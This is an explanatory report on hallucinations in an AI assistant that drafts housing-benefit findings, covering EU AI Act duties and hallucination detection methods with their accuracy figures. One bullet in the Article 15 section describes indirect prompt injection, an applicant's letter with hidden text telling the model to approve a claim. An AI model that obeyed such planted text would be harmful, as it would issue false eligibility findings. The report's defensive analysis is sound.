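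Another action, MG-4.1-004, recommends active learning to find cases where the model fails. In active learning, software selects the examples people can learn most from, often those where the model seems least certain. This could help caseworkers find bad drafts faster than they would by reading at random, but the agency shouldn't calculate its error rate from the selected drafts. If reviewers find errors in 30 of 100 selected drafts, the rate among all drafts could still be 5 per cent. The agency also needs a random sample to estimate that overall rate.

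### Whether the housing assistant is high-risk

The AI Act's accuracy duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, these include systems for the uses listed in Annex III. Point 5(a) of that annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits". The list may change because the European Commission (2025) must review it every year.

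An assistant that drafts findings on eligibility for housing support almost certainly falls under this point, even though a caseworker signs them. In *Essential Services*, its page of examples, the European Commission classifies a system as high-risk if it examines a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission gives the same classification to a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual application for care benefits, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that only told a caseworker whether a particular applicant's insurance payment counts as savings would also be high-risk.

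Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment that a person then makes. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. One of the Commission's examples of an exempt system summarises medical reports for a case handler, who must then review the relevant information in the reports. If the housing agency removed the conclusions from its drafts and kept only a summary of the applicant's savings and household, it could probably claim an exemption. As the article stood in May 2026, before that summer's amendments, the provider still had to document why the system was exempt and register it.

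An exempt summariser has no accuracy duty under the Act, yet a summary that invents an adult son can lead to a wrongful refusal as easily as a full draft can. The Commission relies on the caseworker to check the underlying documents, but a caseworker who reads the whole file gains little from the summary. If the caseworker relies on the summary instead, the reason for the exemption no longer holds.

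The European Commission's examples are also provisional. They accompany its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). In a companion volume, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission says it is seeking feedback before adopting a final version. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, but in September the Commission still referred to a draft in its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

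### Who counts as the provider

Most of the duties fall on the provider. According to the definition attached to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

If the housing agency buys a finished assistant from a software company that sells it for benefit assessments, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency's staff build the assistant on a rented model, or a contractor builds it to order and the agency launches it under its own name, the agency is both provider and deployer.

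An agency can also become a provider without intending to. For example, it might buy a general office assistant, upload the housing regulations and write a prompt that asks for eligibility assessments. Under Article 25(1) of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also warns that this can happen to deployers. The agency would then have to test the assistant on housing claims itself, because the software company never did.

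Deployers that use a high-risk system in decisions about people must tell those people, so applicants for housing support should learn that an AI system helped to draft their assessment. But the provider, not the deployer, has to produce the test results for accuracy.

### Testing and thresholds

These duties will apply to the housing assistant from 2 December 2027, after a postponement in 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the assistant's life. As part of this, the provider must test the assistant before it goes on the market or into service, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

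The requirement that thresholds be "prior defined" prevents the provider from choosing one after seeing the results. If a team measures wrongful refusals at 3.5 per cent and then sets the limit at 4 per cent, it hasn't tested the system against that limit.

"Probabilistic" is less clear, and the article does not explain it. Suppose the provider decides that the assistant may wrongly refuse no more than 2 per cent of eligible claims, and tests it on 300 of them. If the limit applies to the observed rate, the assistant passes with six wrongful refusals, although the true rate could then be close to 4 per cent. If the provider instead wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 2 per cent, it can accept at most one wrongful refusal. Both rules fit the wording of Article 9, so the provider should write down which one it uses before it tests.

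The provider also chooses the accuracy level, because the European Commission's *Article 15* calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. In the example from Section 2, the assistant wrongly refused 15 of 250 eligible claims, or 6 per cent. It would fail a 2 per cent limit, but the provider could set a 7 per cent limit in advance for the next version and pass with the same performance, if it could defend 7 per cent as appropriate for decisions about people's rent. Under Article 9 the remaining risk must also be acceptable, but the text doesn't specify who judges that. For benefit systems the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43, so no outside body has to approve the limit before launch, though a market surveillance authority might question it later.

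The EU AI Act does not define a metric for hallucination. A provider could count wrong conclusions, false statements or unsupported citations, and get a different rate from each. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but no harmonised standard specifies a metric yet.

Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently with respect to accuracy throughout their lifecycle, but this may not cover the two opposite drafts on the insurance payment. An assistant that made errors in 5 per cent of drafts every month would arguably comply even if the errors fell on different applicants each time it ran. Article 9 fits the problem better, because it requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to inconsistencies within the system.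 A cautious provider would run each test claim several times and report how often the conclusion changed.

Two other parts of Article 15 bear on false output in the assistant:

- High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their output. An applicant could upload a letter with hidden text telling the model to approve the claim. NIST describes this technique as indirect prompt injection, and an assistant that obeyed the text would produce a false finding.
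- Systems that continue to learn after launch must avoid biased outputs influencing later ones as far as possible. If the agency adds signed decisions to the database that the assistant searches, a mistake in January can reappear as a precedent in March. It isn't clear whether this counts as learning, since the model itself doesn't change. The agency should test for it in any case.

### What the provider must declare

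Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the accuracy that the provider tested for and that users can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people.

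For the housing assistant, with the results from the earlier examples, the relevant part might read like this:

- Intended purpose: drafts assessments of housing support claims for a caseworker, who checks the file and signs.
- Wrongful refusals: 6 per cent of eligible claims (15 of 250; 95 per cent interval roughly 3 to 10 per cent).
- Wrongful approvals: 3 per cent of ineligible claims (5 of 150; roughly 1 to 8 per cent).
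- Unsupported findings: 5 per cent of drafts (20 of 400; roughly 3 to 7 per cent).
- Known limits: lower accuracy on poor scans; no tests on files in other languages.
- Human oversight: the caseworker opens every cited page before signing.
- Planned changes: new income and savings limits each January.

Article 13 doesn't explicitly require intervals, separate rates for refusals and approvals, or the line on unsupported findings. The provider could try to declare only that the assistant reaches the right conclusion in 95 per cent of cases, which is also true of these results. An agency should ask for the fuller declaration before it buys.

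The Act requires the provider to declare the AI system's accuracy, so the provider should declare the 6 per cent. It might prefer to advertise the 1.2 per cent of wrongful refusals that remained after caseworkers corrected the drafts. That figure is useful as evidence about human oversight, although another agency's caseworkers may not achieve it.

The provider also keeps a technical file for the authorities, which is longer than the instructions. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this file to contain the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the assistant uses a model from another company, the provider must describe how it used or modified that model. The provider must also list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe its own solutions in detail.

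Point 4 of the annex may be the most useful to an inspector. It requires providers to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the specific system. A provider that had counted citations without checking them would have trouble writing that explanation. NIST asks for similar evidence in MS-2.13-001, so an agency could use one document for both, but a provider under the AI Act has a legal duty to produce it.

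### Monitoring after launch

The declared figures can become outdated quickly. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must therefore collect and analyse performance data throughout the assistant's lifetime and check whether it still meets the requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. That is three months before the duties start to apply to benefit systems, so providers will probably have to write their plans before they see the template.

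A software company that sells the assistant can see how often it runs, but the evidence of errors is at the agency, in caseworkers' corrections and tribunal rulings. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide. The contract should require the agency to provide that data, and should explain how the agency will first remove personal details from case files. Otherwise the company may learn only about errors that prompt complaints.

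As part of risk management, Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data and take suitable measures. If corrections in February show that the assistant still applies the old €6,000 savings limit, these measures could include removing old regulations from the database and adding a test claim with savings between the old and new limits, such as the applicant's €6,500.

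### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The company that trained the underlying language model has different duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model can write poems, code or legal summaries, so it has no single intended purpose for which its developer could declare an accuracy level. The developer isn't responsible for the housing assistant's 6 per cent unless it also sells the assistant.

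The developer must still document the model. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* begins with a general description of the model, including its intended tasks. The developer must also give companies and agencies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. That information could help the housing agency choose a model, but it is unlikely to include an error rate for benefit claims.

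Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. They must evaluate their models, reduce this risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter covers documentation, and its copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting website owners' refusals to let companies collect their content for training. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

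Factual errors such as an incorrect savings limit matter in the safety chapter mainly when they contribute to a systemic risk, and one agency's wrongful refusals would hardly qualify. Under Commitment 8, for example, developers that sign the code must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. A developer could do all of this well and still sell a model that sometimes makes up facts, such as nonexistent household members.

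The Code can't reasonably be expected to prevent that, since the developer doesn't know which regulations the agency uses or what its case files look like. But the developer can control when the model changes. If it replaces the model behind the agency's assistant without notice, the declared error rates may no longer hold, and neither the provider nor the agency would know why the drafts had become worse. NIST recommends that vendor contracts address changes to AI systems over time (GV-6.2-007) and let organisations evaluate a supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006). The housing assistant's contract should at least guarantee a fixed model version and enough notice to rerun the 400 test claims before that version changes.

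## How hallucination detectors work

A hallucination detector can do part of the citation checking for the housing agency's 400 test drafts, which would otherwise take 160 hours. It takes the text, sometimes with the source documents or data from inside the model, and returns a score or a flag. Every detector measures something that tends to accompany truth, such as whether the model gives the same answer twice or whether a retrieved passage supports a sentence, rather than truth itself, so it misses errors that don't affect the measurement.

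Detectors also differ in how much text they judge at once. Some score a whole response, others a sentence, a claim or a few words. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that software can combine scores for the parts into a score for the whole, but can't recover the parts' scores from the whole's. If a detector flags a two-page draft as a whole, the caseworker has to reread all of it.

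### Agreement between repeated samples

A language model that has learned a fact well tends to repeat it from one run to the next, while invented details tend to change. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this difference to detect hallucinations. They had GPT-3 write encyclopedia-style passages about 238 people, and then 20 more versions of each passage with a more random choice of words. Their software compared every sentence of the original passage with the 20 versions and gave it a high score if few of them agreed. To test the scores, they labelled all 1,908 sentences in the original passages by hand and found at least a minor inaccuracy in about 73 per cent.

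In the simplest version, a language model reads one sentence and one of the extra passages and answers whether the passage supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average across the passages. Suppose the housing assistant's draft says the applicant lives with an adult son, and the agency generates 20 more drafts from the same file. If two of them mention a son and 18 don't, the sentence scores 0.9. The applicant's savings of €6,500 appear in all 20 drafts, so the sentence about savings scores 0.

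Manakul and colleagues tried four other comparisons. One uses a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. They ignored the "neither" result and scored only contradiction against entailment. This matters when an extra draft doesn't mention the household. The language model in the simplest version would probably answer no, which raises the score, while the classifier still scores contradiction against entailment with little evidence for either. The other three use the similarity of the closest sentences, the answers to multiple-choice questions about the passage, and how rare a sentence's words are in the extra drafts.

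All five methods need only text, so they work with any model the agency can query, but the assistant has to write extra drafts. The drafts must also be generated with some randomness. Without it, the assistant may write nearly the same draft 20 times, and even perfect agreement between them would not be evidence that they are accurate.

Later methods vary more than the choice of words. In *SAC3* (2023), the software also rephrases the question and puts it to a second model. In one example, the first model answers that 3691 is not a prime number, and the second correctly answers that it is. Qi and colleagues also describe using an examiner model to ask the first model follow-up questions and look for contradictions, or using software to reconstruct the question from the answer. If the reconstruction differs a lot from the original question, the answer is suspect.

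### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, a narrower use of the word than NIST's.

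The calculation has three steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, ten in most of the experiments.
2. It sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller inference model decides this, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group.
3. It calculates the entropy of the groups:

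H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to that group. The simplest estimate of p(c) is the group's share of the sampled answers.

The housing agency could ask its assistant ten times whether the pending insurance payment of €2,000 counts as savings, and get these answers:

| Meaning | Answers | p(c) | −p(c) log p(c) |
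|---|---|---|---|
| It counts | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| It does not count | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| It does not count until the insurer pays it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give the maximum, log 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.39. Wording makes no difference, so the six answers in the first group count as one meaning even if they are six different sentences. An entropy based on exact wording would treat those sentences as six different answers.

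The entropy, however, depends heavily on the grouping. "It does not count" doesn't imply anything about the insurer, so the software keeps the tenth answer separate, although that answer leads to the same decision on today's claim. If a caseworker merged the two groups, the entropy would fall to 0.67. In a similar case, Farquhar and colleagues' software separated answers with the year 1998 from answers with the date 1 October 1998 and wrongly predicted a confabulation. The automatic groupings in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also differed from a human rater's. An agency should therefore set its threshold using its own questions instead of copying one from a paper.

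The score also applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't identify the right answer. The six answers that count the payment and the three that don't all have the same score of 0.90. If the regulations exclude pending payments, the six answers in the majority are wrong.

The standard version of the method calculates p(c) from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of each answer, adding them up within each group. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested the counting version used in the table, which worked about as well. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that small perturbations of a model can change the probabilities used in the standard version a lot, and proposes a method that adjusts the result for that instability.

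A housing assessment contains many statements, and two drafts may put them in a different order, so Farquhar and colleagues checked longer texts claim by claim. Software split the text into factual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered each question three more times, and the software calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A draft with 12 findings and two questions per finding would need 72 extra answers, plus all the comparisons between them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a Bayesian estimate that takes less computation. It uses a probability distribution over how the model's answers spread across different meanings to estimate the entropy.

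In the original experiments, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages from the models, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The housing assistant always has passages to work from, so its remaining errors may be of a different kind from those they studied.

### Errors that the model repeats

If the assistant's search returns last year's regulations, all ten answers about the savings limit will probably be €6,000. They would then form one group, with p(c) = 1, and since log 1 is 0, the entropy would be 0. SelfCheckGPT would also give the sentence a score of 0. Both methods measure disagreement between answers, and there is none when the model makes the same mistake every time. Repeating the search for each sample wouldn't help, because the same query to the same database normally returns the same outdated text.

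Errors from a model's training can be as consistent as correct answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) separates four causes of hallucination: wrong knowledge, insufficient knowledge or reasoning ability, too much randomness, and a lack of faithfulness. Measuring uncertainty often exposes the last three, but wrong knowledge usually comes with low uncertainty.

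A model can be confidently wrong about something it knows. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions to which the model knew the answer. The model was highly certain of its false answer in 9 to 43 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), some of the same false answers recurred in different settings, so bad luck in the choice of words doesn't explain them.

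Rephrasing the question can expose some of these errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small open models on factual questions without giving them documents. When a model answered wrongly, they tried about ten other wordings, along with different instructions and levels of randomness. In 62 per cent of cases, at least one variation produced the right answer. In 36 per cent, the model stayed wrong and never expressed doubt. In the remaining 2 per cent, it never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

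The researchers then added an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36 to 4 per cent, mostly because the model admitted uncertainty instead. An agency can add such an instruction with very little effort. The few errors that remain are especially hard to detect from the output, since the model asserts them even when the prompt allows it not to answer.

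Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean persistent errors, while Farquhar and colleagues use it to mean arbitrary errors, which are nearly the opposite. NIST's definition covers both, so if a supplier promises to detect confabulations, the agency should ask which kind it means.

Step-by-step reasoning may make hallucinations even harder to detect. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that the written steps convey false confidence, which makes uncertainty-based methods less effective at finding errors.

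### Entailment checks against the documents

A detector can catch an error that the model repeats only by comparing the answer with something outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the retrieved documents are the obvious choice. This technique is older than SelfCheckGPT, since researchers were checking automatic summaries against their sources before chatbots became common.

A natural language inference model takes a retrieved passage as the premise and a sentence from the draft as the hypothesis. Page 3 of the case file records a household of one, so the model labels the sentence about the adult son "contradiction". If the draft also mentions a rented garage that appears nowhere in the file, the model labels that sentence "neutral". When every finding in an assessment needs a source, the agency should count both as errors.

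A case file is long, and most of it is irrelevant to any one sentence. Qi and colleagues describe several ways to find the relevant part first. Software can split the source into segments and compare the sentence with each, or turn the sentence into a question and check whether the source gives the same answer. The housing assistant's citations already point to a page, which makes the search easier. But if the detector reads only that page, a correct finding with the wrong page number will look unsupported, and the detector will miss any contradiction on another page.

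An entailment check can't reveal an error in the source, because it measures only whether an answer is faithful to that source. If the database still holds last year's regulations, the check passes the old limit of €6,000 and flags the correct €8,000 as a contradiction. To catch the outdated limit, the agency needs a different control, such as a script that compares the date of each regulation in the database with the date in the official register.

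Omissions are also hard to find this way. In one of the two drafts on the insurance payment, the assistant left out the payment and proposed an approval, but every sentence of that draft could follow from the file. Qi and colleagues mention research on legal analysis that treats such gaps as a separate type of error from hallucinations.

Detectors can wrongly flag correct conclusions, since conclusions often depend on several passages at once. If the applicant's savings do come to €8,500, this follows from a bank statement, a letter from the insurer and a rule on pending payments taken together, not from any one of them.

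Newer detectors mark the unsupported words directly. Belikova and Rykov list LettuceDetect, from 2025, among the models trained to label individual words or spans. RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of generated answers, provides suitable training examples. Its labels distinguish text that conflicts with the source from text that has no basis in it, and evident errors from subtle ones. Detectors of this type need no access to the model that wrote the answer, but they depend on their training examples. Qi and colleagues warn that a detector trained on news summaries may fail badly in another field, so the agency would have to test one on its own case files.

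### Splitting a text into claims

One sentence can contain both true and false statements. For example, the assistant might write: "The applicant, who lives with an adult son, has savings of €6,500, which is above the limit of €6,000." Software can split this into four claims and check each separately:

- The applicant lives with an adult son.
- The applicant has savings of €6,500.
- The limit is €6,000.
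- The savings are above the limit.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checks biographies against Wikipedia. It splits each biography into short factual statements and labels each statement as supported or unsupported. The score is the share of supported statements. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) also extracts claims and checks them one by one, but it gets its evidence from web searches.

The score depends heavily on the evidence. If the software checks the example against the case file and last year's regulations, only the claim about the son is wrong, and the sentence scores 75 per cent. If it uses the current regulations instead, which set the limit at €8,000, the third and fourth claims also fail and the score drops to 25 per cent. A web search would help check the limit if it found the ministry's new page rather than an old one, but it couldn't confirm who lives with the applicant, because case files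 aren't on the web.

How the software splits the text also changes the score. If it divided the second claim into "the applicant has savings" and "the savings are €6,500", four out of five claims would agree with the old regulations, and the score would rise from 75 to 80 per cent without any change to the draft. Each claim also has to make sense alone, since nobody can check "it is above the limit" without knowing what "it" is. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat the splitting as part of the detector. They suggest converting the verdicts on claims into verdicts on whole sentences when comparing tools, although this makes it harder to locate the error.

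Software that checks each claim separately can miss a wrong conclusion drawn from correct claims. The file may confirm that the applicant has savings of €6,500, and the regulations may confirm that the limit is €8,000, but the draft could still conclude that the applicant has too much money. The software catches this error only if it extracts the conclusion as a claim and compares the two figures.

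This approach is slow and takes a lot of computation for long texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which requires several searches and calls to a language model. To reduce this work, some systems first remove claims that aren't worth checking. Others focus on precision. Qi and colleagues describe a 2025 method in which Liu and colleagues split both the generated text and its source into small facts, so that the software compares units of similar size.

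### LLM judges

An LLM judge can make many of these comparisons from written instructions. The agency gives it the criteria, the draft and usually the documents, and asks for a verdict or a score. G-Eval (2023) and RAGAS (2024) are early examples.

If the judge has the documents, it can check faithfulness, but outdated regulations will mislead it as they would an entailment model. Without the documents, it has to rely on its training and might accept the €6,000 limit because most of the text it learned from predated the January change. Qi and colleagues warn that such checks can become circular, with one model's hallucination confirming another's. The risk is probably greatest when the agency uses the same model to write and judge the drafts.

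A judge's advantage is that the agency can ask it for almost anything. The agency can have it list every asset in the case file that the draft leaves out, which would expose the missing insurance payment. The judge can also add up the applicant's savings again, or explain each verdict and mark the words at fault. An explanation helps the caseworker find the suspected error in the draft, but the explanation can be wrong, just as the verdict can.

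Some methods have the model assess its own answer. The simplest asks it to state how confident it is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenHalDet* that this is generally less informative than comparing several samples. In another method, P(True), the model sees several of its own answers and judges whether the main one is true or false. The detector then uses the probability the model assigned to "true" rather than the reply itself.

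Running a large judge on every draft takes a lot of compute, so developers also train smaller models to reproduce its scores for live monitoring. But Qi and colleagues point out that a detector trained on a judge's verdicts can't correct the judge's biases. If the judge regularly fails to flag missing assets, the smaller model will learn the same error.

### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is false. Azaria and Mitchell trained one in 2023 to classify whole statements as true or false.

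Obeso and colleagues extended the idea to long texts by concentrating on entities, such as names, dates and citations. An invented court case has a clear beginning and end in the text, so every token in it can have a label. They built their detector in three steps:

1. They had several open models write long, detailed texts about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects.
2. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinated.
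3. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the hidden states in one of the model's last layers.

For each token, the simplest probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens. This is useful because an error is often shorter than the entity that contains it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

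The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe can flag an entity while the model is still writing. The system can then stop and answer "I don't know". This simple probe leaves the model unchanged, but Obeso and colleagues also trained stronger probes that come with small adapters inside the model. The adapters change how the model writes, although training included a penalty to limit this. An agency that installed them should still rerun its 400 test claims, since it would be using a slightly different model.

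The probe can also learn mistakes from its training labels. When a person checked 50 entities, the labels agreed with the person's judgment on 84 per cent of them.

In a housing draft, this probe might flag a regulation that doesn't exist. It is less suited to catching the invented son, because the researchers trained it on facts about the world and not on conflicts with a given document. It may also miss false relationships between real things, such as when a draft cites a real tribunal ruling for something the tribunal never decided. The old €6,000 limit would also be difficult to catch, because it was correct until January.

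Other researchers have built probes to detect conflicts with a source. CH-Wang and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to find unsupported content while a model summarises a document. Lookback Lens (2024) uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. It compares attention on the source with attention on the text the model has just written. Both approaches seem closer to what the housing agency needs.

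Since probes don't depend on disagreement between answers, they may also detect errors that a model repeats. Kim and colleagues found internal signals more useful for persistent errors than the other signs of uncertainty they compared. This advantage probably doesn't extend to the probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. They don't require sampling ten answers, but if all ten would have been wrong in the same way, the correct prediction is still an entropy of 0. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network that can learn more complicated patterns.

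### What works through an API

Many organisations rent a language model through an application programming interface (API). They send text to the supplier's servers and receive text back, but they have no access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or its hidden states, so they can't use detectors that need either.

| Method | What it needs from the model that wrote the text | Works with a text-only API |
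|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT and SAC3 | Several answers | Yes |
| Semantic entropy, counting version | Several answers | Yes |
| Semantic entropy, standard version | Several answers and their token probabilities | No |
| P(True) | Several answers and the probability of "true" | No |
| Entailment checks, claim checks and LLM judges | One answer | Yes |
| Probes and attention methods | Hidden states or attention, and so the model's weights | No |

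Some APIs also return token probabilities, which software can use to check a single answer with little extra computation. Manakul and colleagues explain the idea with the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi is a", after which a model will give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the model spreads the probability over many words because the name doesn't point to one profession, and it may pick a false one. Software can flag sentences with a low average token probability or with one very unlikely word.

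Probabilities alone can mislead, however. A model may split probability the same way between "house" and "home" as between "eligible" and "ineligible", but only the second choice matters to the applicant. GURI, the detector in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026), therefore combines the probabilities with the identity of the tokens.

Sources disagree on how easy it is to get these probabilities. Commercial APIs commonly provide them, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), but many do so only intermittently, according to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026). Access can also change, as it did with GPT-4, which didn't offer token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but did by the time they published. An agency that relies on these probabilities for monitoring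 should have the supplier guarantee access in the contract.

The agency can partly make up for not having the weights by running a separate open model on its own computers. It passes the finished draft through this second model and applies a probe to the hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model also worked on text from others. Belikova and Rykov caution that the substitute changes the signal, so anyone reporting results from such a setup should disclose it. The second model's hidden states also don't show how the first model chose its words.

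A local check avoids sending the applicants' data to a second company, as a judge rented from another supplier would require, though the supplier of the drafting model still receives it. But in experiments by Obeso and colleagues, all the probes did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may lack the knowledge to recognise a correct statement by a larger one. An agency that rents a large model and checks its drafts with a small one should therefore expect some false alarms.

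## How accurate the detectors are

A hallucination detector's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated drafts it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound drafts it leaves unflagged. Many studies combine the two in one score, which can make very different detectors look equally good.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six current judges on 9,852 items from six datasets. One is a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and the other five are decision models, which pick one of several fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The part of the test closest to the housing assistant's work uses RAGTruth, the collection of generated answers mentioned in Section 4. Each judge checked whether anything in an answer contradicted the source or was not supported by it. Human annotators had found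 such content in 943 of the 2,675 answers.

| Judge | Hallucinated answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| d1 | 41% | 7% | 75.8% |
| Clef | 60% | 3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% |

The top three judges have nearly the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. But GPT-6 Sol flags nine times as many sound answers as Perplexity's model, which misses five times as many hallucinated answers as GPT-6 Sol does. An agency that wants to catch nearly every invented household member would choose GPT-6 Sol, while one with few caseworkers to check the flags might have to choose Perplexity's model.

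Perplexity's model caught 96 per cent of the answers with three or more unsupported passages, but only 57 per cent of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 91 per cent of the answers with one. A housing draft that invents an adult son but is otherwise correct has one unsupported passage.

Both models were worse at finding contradictions within a text. GPT-6 Sol missed 63 per cent of the faulty examples in a collection of step-by-step reasoning. This is a concern for drafts that state the applicant's savings and the limit correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from them.

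Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Judging all the RAGTruth answers cost about $11 with GPT-6 Sol and 9 cents with Perplexity's model. At that rate, checking 10,000 texts of similar length with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $41, although case files are usually longer.

### Sampling methods and probes

Studies of sampling methods and probes mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated output a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC is useful for comparing methods before anyone sets a threshold for flagging, but an agency can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

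Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The ranges below cover four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC, answers from retrieved documents | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an inference model | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
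| Semantic entropy | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |
| MIND, a probe trained without human labels | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |

Semantic entropy did little better than guessing on both tasks. Its inventors had tested it without documents, and a model that misreads a document may misread it the same way each time. Li and colleagues also drew five samples per question instead of ten, which may have made the method less accurate.

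The probes did best overall, but their results depended heavily on the model. MIND scored 0.84 on retrieved documents with one model and 0.63 with another. The reference labels came from GPT-4o-mini, so the scores measure agreement with an older model, even where that model was wrong.

A small local model can still be a reasonable choice. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, trained probes on small Qwen3 models that read answers written by other models. The probe on the 4-billion-parameter model beat the best of nine judge models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on two of three benchmarks. Training a probe on a small model also worked better than asking the same model for a verdict. An agency that can't send case files to an outside judge should consider a probe first, if it has labelled examples to train one.

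### How tests inflated the scores

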